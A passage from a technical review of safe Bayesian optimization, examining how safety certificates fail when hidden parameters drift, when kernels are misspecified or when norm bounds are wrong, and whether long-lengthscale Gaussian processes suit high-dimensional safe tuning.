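
Some versions of SafeOpt would never withdraw the certificate. The theoretical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues intersects each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, so the certified set cannot shrink. Their practical version allows shrinking but always keeps the safe seed. Both choices make sense if g is a fixed function of the modeled parameters, but it no longer is once x₃ changes.

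The active-subspace model that Luneau uses also pools, but deliberately. It averages a constraint over the discarded coordinates and adds a noise term to allow for errors in that average. If x₃ is uniformly distributed between −1.2 and 1.2, the average of g is 0.52, although one-sixth of that range is unsafe.

### Hidden coordinates that change

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, tested what happens when something outside the model changes. They used SafeOpt to tune four gains of a small quadcopter's position controller, while a separate attitude controller, which controls the vehicle's tilt, kept its default gains. They then multiplied the attitude gains by 0.65. In simulation, the quadcopter crashed in all 50 runs when SafeOpt kept exploring after the change. It did not crash when the search had stopped after 15 trials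 and the quadcopter kept flying with the best controller found.

Each version crashed twice in ten runs on the real quadcopter when the attitude gains were multiplied by 0.40. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that changing these gains has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong moment of inertia. A change in the vehicle's mass distribution could therefore cause the same problem even if the software is unchanged.

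The ETSO algorithm compares each measurement with the model's prediction. If the gap is too large, ETSO returns to a backup controller, discards nearly all the old data and starts a new search. It never crashed in ten runs on the real quadcopter, which is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, since a method that crashed in 20 percent of runs would still complete ten runs without a crash 11 percent of the time.

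ETSO also detects a change only after a trial has run under the new conditions. Its safety argument assumes that the quadcopter survives this trial and that the backup controller works under all conditions. In the example, ETSO could react after one unsafe trial instead of 21. The backup would then have to restore x₃ or shut the machine down, because no choice of x₁ and x₂ makes g positive.

Other hidden coordinates are beyond the engineer's control. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) tuned two gains of a heating controller in a simulator that used real weather data from a Swiss winter. Each trial lasted a day, and the outside temperature affected which gains were safe. They warn that a model without temperature, trained only on days at 5 °C, would show no added uncertainty on a day at −5 °C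 and could permit unsafe gains. They didn't run a safe search without temperature to test this.

Fiducioso and colleagues made temperature a context, a variable that the model includes but the search cannot choose. Over the season, their method reduced the average cost by 32 percent compared with the existing gains. Sunshine, people in the room and open windows also affect heating but are harder to measure. The model pools over these coordinates by treating most of their combined effect as zero-mean noise. But a window left open all day shifts every measurement that day in the same direction, so its effect isn't independent noise.

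Zhang, Song and Huang (2022), in *An optimization method to compensate accelerator performance drifts*, describe particle accelerators whose performance worsens over days or weeks, often for unknown reasons. Their safe line search gives older measurements less weight. It models the drift as a random walk, which adds variance tσ_d² to a measurement of age t. The operators estimate σ_d by recording the machine's performance with all the controls held fixed.

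For example, if σ_d is 0.1 per trial, an exact measurement of g = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 after 25 trials. With β = 2, the lower bound is then 0, so the certificate is about to expire. A sudden jump could still make the setting unsafe before then. Zhang and colleagues expect occasional violations and do not recommend their method for high-risk applications.

### Holding, logging and allowing for the worst

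The simplest protection is to hold the hidden coordinates constant. On the proton accelerator described earlier, feedback systems keep the beam's current and path steady. Kirschner and colleagues had the search wait for these systems to settle after each change before measuring. Such precautions are necessary even when the model includes every tuned parameter. Their largest proton-beam test varied 16 magnets, so its certificates applied only while the rest of the accelerator behaved as before.

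If x₃ can't be held constant but can be measured, the engineer can log it and include it in the kernel. If the lengthscale for x₃ is 1, then by the earlier calculation with β = 2, a noiseless trial at x₃ = 0 certifies the same x₁ and x₂ only while x₃ stays within 0.47 of zero. At x₃ = 1.2, the lower bound is −1.26.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a safety theorem for contexts, such as a robot's battery level or the weather. They multiply the kernel over the parameters by a kernel over the context. The guarantee covers all contexts jointly, but β must account for the information gain over parameters and contexts together. Every context that occurs must have at least one setting already known to be safe. When a new context has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert. The context must also be known before the trial and stay the same until it ends.

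*Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021) reports tests on a real machine in which a feed-forward gain or the rotational damping changed suddenly. The search found good controllers for the new conditions without violating its constraints. Holzapfel and colleagues note that this approach requires measurements of what changed, whereas ETSO does not. Another option is to infer the context, as in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024), which combines a safe learning algorithm with a classifier that identifies the context from outside measurements with statistical guarantees.

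If x₃ can be neither held nor measured, the engineer can certify (x₁, x₂) only when the lower bound is at least 0 for every value x₃ might take. This requirement is strict. In the example with lengthscale 1, a single trial at x₃ = 0 can cover values of x₃ from −0.47 to 0.47, but only at the tested x₁ and x₂. If x₃ might reach 1.2, no setting of (x₁, x₂) meets the requirement, which is correct because none is safe at x₃ = 1.2.

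*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar worst-case rule to changes over time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, includes time in the kernel and subtracts a margin for the largest possible change in g from one time step to the next. If x₃ moves by at most 0.1 per trial and stays between −1.2 and 1.2, g changes by at most 0.23 per trial. An exact measurement of g = 1 then guarantees safety for four more trials.

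In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, the safe region moved so far that the seed became unsafe, but SafeOpt still counted it as safe. In a simulated gas-compressor station, TVSafeOpt's certified sets had 73.9 percent fewer violations than SafeOpt's. But they also covered 40 percent less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total regret was 75 percent higher.

### Settings that leave the slice

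A search can leave the modeled subspace even if nothing outside the model drifts. Clipping causes this in REMBO, and Letham and colleagues prevent it in ALEBO with linear constraints. Rounding or a saturated actuator can also move a setting off the subspace, so the control software should compare the executed setting with the requested one. A full-space kernel can then use the executed setting, but the software must make the comparison before the trial to prevent an unsafe evaluation.

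Old data can cause the same problem. Suppose an earlier search ran at x₃ = 0, and operators have since moved x₃ to 1.2. If a new search reuses those trials in a model of only x₁ and x₂, all its initial certificates are false. A full-space kernel can use the same data without this error because it accounts for the change in x₃.

HdSafeBO is vulnerable to this problem because its map into the low-dimensional space can merge settings that are far apart. In the 1,000-parameter test, Wei and colleagues used the first 200 of the 500 trials as starting data. Unless all 200 lay on the same 50-dimensional slice, the model assigned some of the results to settings that the machine never ran.

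Changing the subspace during a search raises two further problems. A new slice needs its own safe starting point, and a slice at x₃ = 1.2 has none. If the algorithm learns the subspace from data, the change also affects which trials count as the same point. Two trials that differ only in x₃, one at 0 and the other at 1.2, coincide in a model of x₁ and x₂ but not in a model of x₁ and x₃. SafeLineBO avoids both problems when it changes lines, because each new line passes through a setting certified earlier and one kernel covers all the parameters.

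The last risk comes after the search, when the algorithm turns a reduced solution into a full setting. In the active-subspace method that Luneau uses, many full settings share the same reduced coordinates, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm. Suppose the safety function were g(x) = 1 − (x₃ − 1.2)² and all trials had run at x₃ = 1.2, where g is 1. The smallest-norm setting has x₃ = 0, where g is −0.44. To avoid this, the engineer can keep the hidden coordinates at their tested values or certify the new setting with a full-space kernel before running it. Luneau's shift toward caution helps only if it is large enough to cover the error at the chosen setting.

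### What each certificate covers

The table assumes the kernel, B and β are valid wherever a method relies on them. Everything outside the listed parameters must also stay the same, unless a row mentions changing conditions.

| Method | What the certificate covers | Additional assumption |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on all D parameters | Any setting of those parameters | None |
| SafeOpt with a low-order additive kernel | Any setting, including untried combinations | g has no interactions that the kernel leaves out |
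| SafeOpt on a fixed slice, with the restricted kernel | Settings on the slice | The machine runs exactly x₀ + Ay |
| SafeOpt with clipping and a kernel over y | Clipped settings, as a function of y | The clipped g fits the kernel over y |
| SafeLineBO with a full-space kernel | Settings on the current line | The machine runs settings exactly on the line |
| SafeOpt with a reduced model and pooled trials | Every setting with the certified reduced coordinates | The discarded coordinates do not affect g |
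| Luneau's shifted active-subspace model | A chosen share of random settings, with no guarantee for the optimized one | The sample represents the settings of interest |
| HdSafeBO with β = 2 | Decoded settings, each with at least a 2.3 percent chance of being safe | The embedding preserves distances, including those to the initial trials |
| SafeOpt with contexts | Settings under the measured context | Each context has a known safe setting and stays constant during the trial |
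| TVSafeOpt | Settings at the current time step | The engineer knows a limit on how fast g changes |
| ETSO | Settings under the current conditions, until they change | ETSO detects every important change, the machine survives the first trial after it, and the backup is always safe |

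## How much safety survives when the model is known to be imperfect?

An engineer who models g with a low-order additive kernel usually believes only that g is approximately a sum of low-order terms. The misspecification ε is the largest gap, over all settings, between g and the nearest function h that the model can represent with norm at most B. If the engineer knows an upper bound on ε, a valid safety certificate still exists, but it must allow for an error much larger than ε.

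### A lower bound that covers the gap

The gap between g and h at x is m(x) = g(x) − h(x). Each trial measures h(x) + m(x) plus noise. The corrected bound follows in four steps.

1. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights w = (K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x). If the trials had measured h alone, the usual confidence theorem would apply. The gaps shift the prediction by Σᵢ wᵢm(xᵢ).
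2. The t gaps form a vector of length at most ε√t, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the shift is at most ‖w‖ε√t.
3. The variance σ² equals λ‖w‖² plus a term that is never negative. Therefore ‖w‖ ≤ σ/√λ, and the shift is at most ε√(t/λ)·σ.
4. This gives a lower bound on h. Since g can lie another ε below h, the bound on g is

g(x) ≥ μ_t(x) − (β + ε√(t/λ))σ_t(x) − ε.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021) proved the limit on the shift in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, for use in optimizing f. The last ε matters only when the bound must hold for the true function.

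For g = 1 − 2x₁x₂, the best first-order fit is 0.5 too low at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 0.5 too high at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so ε is 0.5. (With squared-exponential terms ε is slightly larger, because functions with finite norm can approach that fit but not equal it.) After trials at the first three corners, the model predicts the value at (1, 1) by adding the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and subtracting the value at (0, 0). The fit's errors at those three corners put the prediction 3ε above the fit, and the true value is ε below the fit, so the prediction is too high by 4ε, or 2.

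Subtracting ε alone gives a bound of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which wrongly certifies the unsafe corner. The full correction avoids this mistake. As the noise variance λ shrinks, σ approaches √(3λ), so the shift term approaches 3ε and the bound approaches 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, the true value. Repeating the trials doesn't reduce the correction, because n trials at each corner multiply t by n and divide σ² by n, and the two changes cancel.

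Increasing the norm bound B doesn't help either, because no first-order function comes closer than 0.5 to this g at all four corners. Bogunovic and Krause point out that a large enough B makes ε as small as desired if the kernel is universal, meaning that it can approximate every continuous function, but a first-order kernel isn't universal.

For a model of order q, the corner identity has 2^(q+1) − 1 measurements on its right-hand side, so the prediction can be wrong by 2^(q+1)ε. Raising the order by one doubles this factor but usually lowers ε. The best second-order fit to 1 − 2x₁x₂x₃ has ε = 0.25, and the error at the far corner is again 8 × 0.25 = 2. An engineer who moves from pairs to triples without re-estimating ε has to double the error allowance.

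The error also grows with the number of parameters. The first-order formula for moving ten gains at once adds ten measurements and subtracts nine times the seed value, so it can be wrong by (10 + 9 + 1)ε = 20ε. If every trial measures 1, an ε of 0.05 uses up the entire margin. The general formula is looser and allows about 33ε here. Software can instead use ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is never larger than the formula's shift term and requires only numbers it already has.

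### Why an optimizer can live with ε

Bogunovic and Krause's first algorithm, EC-GP-UCB, knows ε and adds the same shift term to its upper confidence bound on f. Its regret over T trials is at most of order

B√(γ_T T) + √((γ_T + ln(1/δ))γ_T T) + εT√γ_T.

For a kernel whose information gain grows slowly enough, the first two terms become negligible per trial as T grows. The third leaves an average shortfall of order ε√γ_T. A second algorithm achieves nearly the same bound without knowing ε. It runs in episodes of doubling length. In each episode, it repeatedly tries the most uncertain remaining setting, then eliminates settings that look too poor. It may eliminate the best setting, but it always keeps one nearly as good.

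*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) reduces the third term to εT, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm splits the domain into regions and fits a separate model in each, so that a gap in one region can't distort predictions in another. The kernel must satisfy conditions on how its complexity falls in small regions. If γ_T is 20, this removes a factor of about 4.5. The term can't go much lower, since Bogunovic and Krause show that regret proportional to εT is unavoidable in general. For an additive kernel, however, fitting separate regional models gives up the long-range inference that made the kernel attractive.

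An average shortfall of 0.5 in f hardly matters if the best controller scores 30, but a good average for the safety margin g doesn't rule out a serious failure. If g is 1 in 99 trials and −1 in one, its average is 0.98, but the machine may be broken. The optimizer also tends to correct errors about f, because it tries an overrated setting and sees the low score. When it overrates g, the trial that reveals the error is also the accident. Fiedler and colleagues therefore warn that optimizers built for misspecified models may sample unsafe inputs.

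Maran and Szepesvári also bound the prediction error at a single setting, which is closer to what a certificate requires. For some kernels, the amplification of ε grows only logarithmically as the regularization weakens. But this result assumes that trials are drawn at random from a fixed distribution over the whole domain, and a safe search can't collect such data.

### Why safe trials cannot reveal ε

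The engineer cannot estimate ε during the search and adjust the bound accordingly without assuming something more about g, as the following argument shows.

1. A search algorithm chooses each trial from the earlier measurements, possibly with the help of random numbers.
2. Two safety functions that agree at every setting tried so far produce measurements with the same distribution.
3. The algorithm is therefore equally likely to choose any particular next setting under either function.
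4. Suppose the next setting is safe under one function and unsafe under the other. An algorithm that would probably try it in the first case would probably run an unsafe trial in the second.

The functions g = 1 and g = 1 − 2x₁x₂ are such a pair for trials along the two axes. ε is essentially zero for the first and 0.5 for the second. Any estimate of ε, whether from cross-validation, marginal likelihood or a check of the residuals, has the same distribution for both.

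Trials off the axes distinguish these two functions but don't rule out others. For example, the function 1 − 3·max(0, x₁ − 0.3)·max(0, x₂ − 0.3) equals 1 wherever either parameter is at most 0.3, but −0.47 at (1, 1). However far the safe trials extend, some function fits them and becomes unsafe just beyond them. Bogunovic and Krause prove their lower bound on regret in a similar way, with a function that is zero everywhere except at one point that the trials almost surely miss.

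Dense kernels, like additive ones, certify settings that nobody has tried, so they too must rule out functions that would be unsafe there. Both need an assumption from outside the data to do this, so that need isn't an objection to additivity in particular. The assumptions differ in how well an engineer can check them before relying on them.

| Assumption | What the engineer can check safely | What remains unchecked |
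|---|---|---|
| No interactions above order q | Interactions near the seed | Interactions farther out |
| Misspecification at most ε | The gap in a simulator | The gap on the real machine |
| Norm at most B | A lower limit on the norm | Any upper limit |
| Slope at most L | Slopes between safe trials, and physical limits on sensitivity | Steeper slopes elsewhere |
| Noise at most E | Repeated trials at the seed | Rare large errors, and noise that varies with the setting |

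Safe trials can refute any of these assumptions but can't confirm them. The slope limit is easy to interpret because it is the most g can change per unit of gain. A limit on ε is also easy to understand, but it must hold over the whole parameter space, including settings where the machine would fail. The norm has no such plain meaning. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for it and find that numerical methods based on them give lower limits on the norm, whereas a certificate needs an upper limit.

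### What a wrong norm bound does

Fiedler and colleagues also measured how much guessing reduces performance. They generated 100 functions of one parameter, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran each method 10,000 times on every function. SafeOpt always had the correct kernel. Performance is the value found, as a percentage of the distance from the safety threshold to the maximum.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
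|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Cautiously setting the norm bound to twice its correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never got started. A bound that is too low can seem harmless on average across functions but still fail often on a particular one, which matters because an engineer has only one function to tune.

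A wrong kernel caused safety violations even when the norm bound B was set to the function's true norm under the right kernel. With a lengthscale four times too long, roughly a tenth of the runs had a violation. (The paper gives 12.57 percent for all runs but 9.43 percent for the worst function, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Fiedler and colleagues say that SafeOpt and its variants provide cautious behavior in practice, and recommend other methods when a few crashes are acceptable.

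### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

LoSBO, the last method in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' own. It takes safety away from the Gaussian process altogether. After a trial at x with measurement y, it certifies a setting x′ if

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0,

where E limits the size of the noise and L limits the slope of g. The proof takes one line. The true g(x) is at least y − E, and g can fall by at most L‖x − x′‖ on the way to x′. If both limits are valid, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

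The Gaussian process still guides the choice among the certified settings, but its errors can't cause an unsafe trial. An engineer could therefore give LoSBO an additive kernel, relearn the groups after every trial, or tune β freely. If the kernel omitted an interaction, the search would waste trials but wouldn't endanger the machine.

The steepest slope of 1 − 2x₁x₂ on the square is 2.83, so noiseless trials at the three safe corners certify quarter-disks of radius 0.35. Together these cover 29 percent of the square. They stay well away from the unsafe corner, but they also leave out most of the safe region, which covers 85 percent of the square.

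The certified region shrinks quickly as parameters are added. Suppose g can change by up to 2 per unit of each parameter, so L = 2√D. One noiseless measurement of g = 1 then certifies up to 39 percent of the square when D = 2, but only one part in 40 million of the cube when D = 10. The rule also works with other distances, so the engineer can set a separate slope limit for each parameter. A parameter known to have no effect on g gets a limit of zero and drops out, which is a safe way to use low effective dimension. Even if all ten parameters keep a limit of 2, using separate limits enlarges the certified region to about one part in 3.6 million.

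A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching inside each certified ball with a standard continuous optimizer. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on functions of 2, 6 and 10 parameters and compared it only with random search. They obtained L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, which nobody can do on a machine with unsafe settings. No one has yet proved that LoSBO eventually explores everything it safely could.

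The satellite from the earlier section shows why an engineer shouldn't measure L only near the seed. The slope of its stability expression is 1.4 at the original design, but about 14 with one gain 10 percent lower and the other 10 percent higher. Using L = 1.4 would give that unstable combination a lower bound of 0.8. Fiedler and colleagues add that any trials used to estimate L would also have to be safe.

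### Accepting a limited number of violations

Another approach drops the assumptions about g but no longer guarantees that every trial is safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen rate α for any safety function. It uses online conformal prediction to adjust the model's uncertainty intervals according to a running tally of how often they have been wrong.

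- An unsafe trial raises the tally by η(1 − α′), and a safe trial lowers it by ηα′. Here η is a step size, and the algorithm computes α′ from α and the number of trials.
- The confidence width β increases with the tally.
- When the tally reaches 1, β becomes infinite. Only the safe seed then remains available, until enough safe trials have brought the tally down.

The guarantee comes from counting unsafe trials, so it doesn't depend on the kernel. If α′ is 0.1, nine safe trials are needed to offset each unsafe one. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe if the measured value falls below a positive threshold, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. For 100 trials, δ = 0.01 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, that threshold is 0.37.

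In a test with one parameter, Zhang and colleagues gave both SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP a lengthscale three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30 percent for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target of 30 percent and reached 97.5 percent of the best value, compared with 94.5 percent for SafeOpt. When the kernel and B were correct, SafeOpt had no violations, so SAFE-BOCP is safer only when the model is wrong.

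With α = 0.1, a run of 100 trials may include ten unsafe ones, and a trial with g = −0.01 counts the same as one with g = −1. One of the paper's applications is movie recommendation, where an unsafe trial is a film that the user rates below 4 out of 5. Ten unsafe trials do little harm there, but they would end most hardware projects if each one were a crash.

Adding parameters does not weaken the safety guarantee, but the search may make little progress. An additive model that misses several interactions among 20 controller gains will classify many unsafe settings as safe. Testing those settings uses up the allowed violations early, and the algorithm then spends most of its remaining trials at the initial safe point.

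### Bounds from simulated noise and simulated functions

The scenario approach, a tool from control engineering, derives a bound from random samples and calculates how likely the bound is to cover one more draw. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, apply it to measurement noise. They draw noise values from any model that can be sampled, including heavy-tailed ones, and use the largest to set β. This protects against a wrong noise assumption, but the method still assumes the correct kernel and a known norm, so it doesn't protect against an interaction missing from the kernel.

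*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) samples whole functions instead. At each iteration, the method generates many random functions, adjusts each one to fit the measurements, and takes their lowest value at every setting as the lower bound. It needs no norm bound and allows functions with jumps, but it assumes that the true g behaves like another draw from the same source.

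That assumption can hide the same structural error. If the engineer samples only first-order functions, every function that matches the three corner measurements of 1 − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 at (1, 1). The lowest sampled value there is also 1, so the unsafe corner passes. Adding random interaction terms would spread the values out, but the engineer would have to decide how large those terms can be.

Tokmak and colleagues tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm keeps upright, in 20 trials without a violation. Their guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. At the paper's default settings, each trial has at least a 90 percent chance of being safe, with 99.9 percent confidence in that figure. The allowed failure probabilities add up to 200 percent over 20 trials, so summing them gives no guarantee for the run as a whole.

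The method also needs a grid. For one function on a grid of 1,000 points, the classical theory requires 21,338 sampled functions. A refinement that counts how many samples determine the bounds needed only 674 in its final batch. Ten gains with ten values each would give a grid of 10 billion points, and the classical count would be about 200 billion. The refinement might need far fewer samples, but each sampled function would still have 10 billion values. Tokmak and colleagues leave both scaling and robustness to a wrong sampling model for future work.

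### Stopping a bad trial

Interlocks and backup controllers protect the machine when the algorithm wrongly certifies an input as safe. Fiedler and colleagues give the example of GoSafe, a 2021 safe-learning algorithm that builds a backup controller into the search.

Both devices assume that the machine's motion will let them detect trouble while there is still time to recover. Engineers can test this directly, for instance by triggering the backup during flights with a controller they trust. Tuning more gains doesn't require a larger test, because a quadrotor has the same position, speed and tilt to monitor whether the search tunes four gains or 48. However, the gains being tuned can still make the quadrotor fail faster than engineers anticipated in the tests.

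The earlier experiments give some evidence for both safeguards. The proton accelerator's interlock stopped the beam without relying on the faulty model, and the real quadcopter never crashed when its search could return to a backup controller. Neither safeguard helps when the harm is immediate, as with a badly chosen pulse of spinal stimulation, which is over before a therapist can react.

When an interlock reliably limits the damage, an unsafe trial results in a restart and some lost time. The engineer can then reasonably aim for a chosen violation rate and use an additive model of g for its speed, with an allowance for the stops it causes.

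## Is special structure needed, or will an ordinary kernel with longer lengthscales do?

Two papers from 2024 showed that, in optimization without safety constraints, an ordinary kernel with long enough lengthscales often matches or beats additive kernels and low-dimensional embeddings, even with thousands of parameters. This largely contradicts the belief that led many researchers to adopt those methods, which was that an ordinary Gaussian process fails beyond about 20 parameters.

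### Distances grow with the square root of D

Two random points in the D-dimensional unit cube are typically about √(D/6) apart. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the squared-exponential kernel gives them a correlation of about e^(−D/3), or 0.0003 for 24 parameters. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, calculated that in this case even 5,000 evenly spread trials are almost independent.

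They let the lengthscale grow with √D to cancel the growth in distance. For D = 25, opposite corners of the cube are 5 apart. The correlation between them is e^−50, effectively zero, with a lengthscale of 0.5, and e^−2, or 0.14, with a lengthscale of 2.5.

Hvarfner and colleagues give each parameter its own lengthscale, with a log-normal prior under which ln ℓ has mean √2 + ½ ln D and standard deviation √3. The most likely value under this prior is about 0.2√D, which is 1.0 for 25 parameters and 16 for 6,392. The prior is broad, so the measurements can move a lengthscale far from this value. Almost everything else in the method is standard, hence the name "vanilla".

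The same paper explains how short lengthscales spoil a search. Many researchers thought that the optimizer wastes its trials at the edges of the cube, where uncertainty is greatest. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that expected improvement, a common rule that picks the trial with the largest average gain over the best value so far, does nearly the opposite. If past trials are almost independent, the correlation ρ between the next trial and the best one satisfies

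ρ√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (y_max − c)/σ_f,

where y_max is the best value, c is the model's prior mean and σ_f is its prior standard deviation. If the best value is one standard deviation above the mean, ρ is at least 0.54, so the next trial lies within 1.1 lengthscales of the best setting. With 25 parameters and a lengthscale of 0.5, that is about a quarter of the typical distance between random points.

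On this view, additive kernels and embeddings help mainly because they make trials more strongly correlated, which lowers the maximum information gain. Longer lengthscales have the same effect and don't require choosing groups of variables or embedding directions.

### Results without safety constraints

Hvarfner and colleagues compared their method with competitors that included random tree decompositions and a successor to BAxUS, on five problems with 124 to 6,392 parameters. Their method found the best settings on three: 180 settings of a regression on DNA data (Lasso-DNA), 388 settings of a support vector machine (SVM), and 6,392 controller parameters of a simulated humanoid. It came second on a car design problem called MOPTA08 and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant.

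Assuming special structure still helped when the function had it. SAASBO, whose prior favors models in which most parameters have no effect, performed best on average on test functions with four or six important parameters among up to 1,000. Hvarfner and colleagues expect tailored methods to perform best whenever an engineer knows that the methods' assumptions hold.

*Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result on 11 problems with 30 to 388 parameters. Some of the test functions were sums of low-order terms, which should favor additive kernels, yet ordinary kernels performed best or close to best on every problem.

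They traced the earlier failures to a numerical problem. Software usually fits lengthscales by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood. For the squared-exponential kernel, this gradient shrinks so fast with distance that it can fall below the computer's rounding error, leaving the lengthscales at their starting values. In tests, fitting failed with 200 or more parameters when the lengthscales started at 0.5, but never failed when they started at √D.

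The newest comparison supports the ordinary method but leaves out additive kernels. *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimizers on six problems, with 20 runs of up to 1,000 trials each. It found no compelling evidence that a more complex model, such as a Bayesian neural network, beats a well-implemented Gaussian process, and it found that several published comparisons had used weak or faulty versions of the ordinary method. On each of three synthetic functions, however, a different optimizer won by a wide margin, so the choice of problems can decide the ranking.

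### Why does it work?

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, doubt that longer lengthscales produce an accurate model of the whole space. They also attribute the earlier failures to vanishing gradients, but they credit local search for success with around 1,000 parameters. Their method puts no prior on the lengthscales and instead starts each fit with them at √D/10. It also considers extra candidates made by changing about 20 parameters of a good setting. It performed about as well as the scaled prior on four problems.

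The extra candidates may not be necessary. When Doumont and colleagues switched off a similar feature in the vanilla method for *BO-Arena*, its performance did not change. Adding trust regions, which confine the search to boxes around good settings, didn't help either. A search can stay local without these features. Papenmeier and colleagues measured the length of the shortest path through all of an optimizer's trials, and the method with the scaled prior had the lowest value on all four problems.

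*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the squared-exponential kernel with a linear one. A plain linear model always sends the optimizer to the boundary of the cube, because its uncertainty grows with distance from the center. The paper prevented this by first mapping the cube onto a sphere in D + 1 dimensions, where all points are equally far from the center. This model matched the vanilla method on problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, even though the 1,000 trials on the largest problem were too few to estimate one slope per parameter.

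On most problems, the linear model was less accurate than the squared-exponential kernel at randomly placed points. At points an optimizer had chosen, the two were about equally accurate. An optimizer can therefore succeed with a model that is wrong over most of the space, as long as the model is accurate enough where the optimizer searches. A safety certificate, however, needs valid bounds at every setting the algorithm might certify.

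The benchmarks may also be easier than they look. Papenmeier and colleagues found that in the best settings for MOPTA08, only about 31 of the 124 parameters usually took values inside their range. The rest were mostly at a limit, and randomizing them did much less harm than randomizing the others. For Lasso-DNA, the corresponding count was about 69 of 180. An ordinary kernel can fit very long lengthscales to the less important parameters, so its success on these benchmarks doesn't show that real problems lack low-dimensional structure.

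Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, challenge the idea that the simplest kernels are enough. Their system uses a language model to propose new kernel formulas, converts them to code and discards those that fail a numerical validity check. Before each trial, it selects the kernel that best predicts each past measurement from the others. The table compares average results over four runs.

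| Problem and number of parameters | Better score | Squared-exponential, scaled prior | Linear on a sphere | Discovered kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover path, 100 | Higher | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.35 |
| MOPTA08, 124 | Lower | 217.8 | 246.8 | 216.8 |
| Lasso-DNA, 180 | Lower | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.286 |
| SVM, 388 | Lower | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.056 |
| Humanoid, 6,392 | Higher | 503 | 638 | 763 |

The discovered kernels had an average rank of 1.2 among 17 methods, compared with 6.6 for the squared-exponential kernel. Their lead was large on the rover and humanoid problems and small on the rest. The linear kernel did clearly worse than the squared-exponential one on MOPTA08 and SVM, which conflicts with the earlier finding that it is competitive everywhere. The choice of kernel evidently matters, but no one has a settled explanation of what makes a kernel work well.

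### What a long lengthscale assumes about safety

We can learn little about safety from these experiments. MOPTA08 originally had 68 constraints, but the benchmark turns them into a penalty on the score, so violating one only worsens the score. The optimizers also typically begin by trying 20 or 30 settings from across the whole cube without first checking that they are safe.

No published study appears to test lengthscales scaled with √D under a safety constraint. The closest evidence is in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026), which applies SafeOpt to simulated mobile-phone antennas. It compared lengthscales of 1 and 4, and the longer one led to more exploration but a higher risk of unsafe settings. This comparison shows the effect of a longer lengthscale, not of increasing the lengthscale with the number of parameters.

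Longer lengthscales help a safe search because each trial certifies a larger region. With β = 2, one trial certifies points within 0.47 lengthscales, as in the earlier examples. A trial at the center of a 25-dimensional cube therefore certifies about two parts in 10¹⁹ of the volume if the lengthscale is 0.5, and about 3 percent if it is 2.5.

This improvement requires the norm bound B to stay at 2 while the lengthscale grows, which is a strong assumption. With B = 2 and a lengthscale of 2.5, moving any single parameter across its whole range changes g by at most 0.78. One measurement of g = 1 therefore certifies the full range of each parameter varied alone, much as it did with the first-order additive kernel. Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling treats each parameter as having a fairly small effect. That assumption may suit a score that depends a little on each of hundreds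 of settings, but changing a single feedback gain can make a machine unstable.

Suppose g falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.5. To allow this drop, B must be at least 2.25 with a lengthscale of 0.5, and at least 10 with a lengthscale of 2.5. If the engineer uses the longer lengthscale but leaves β at 2, the lower bound at the unsafe point is 0.58, and the algorithm certifies the point as safe.

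Correcting B removes the false certificate but also most of the benefit of the longer lengthscale. With β set to these minimum values of B, one measurement of g = 1 certifies points up to 0.21 away with the short lengthscale and 0.25 away with the long one. A lengthscale five times as long extends the reach by less than a fifth. Longer lengthscales speed up a safe search only if g is smoother than the engineer assumed.

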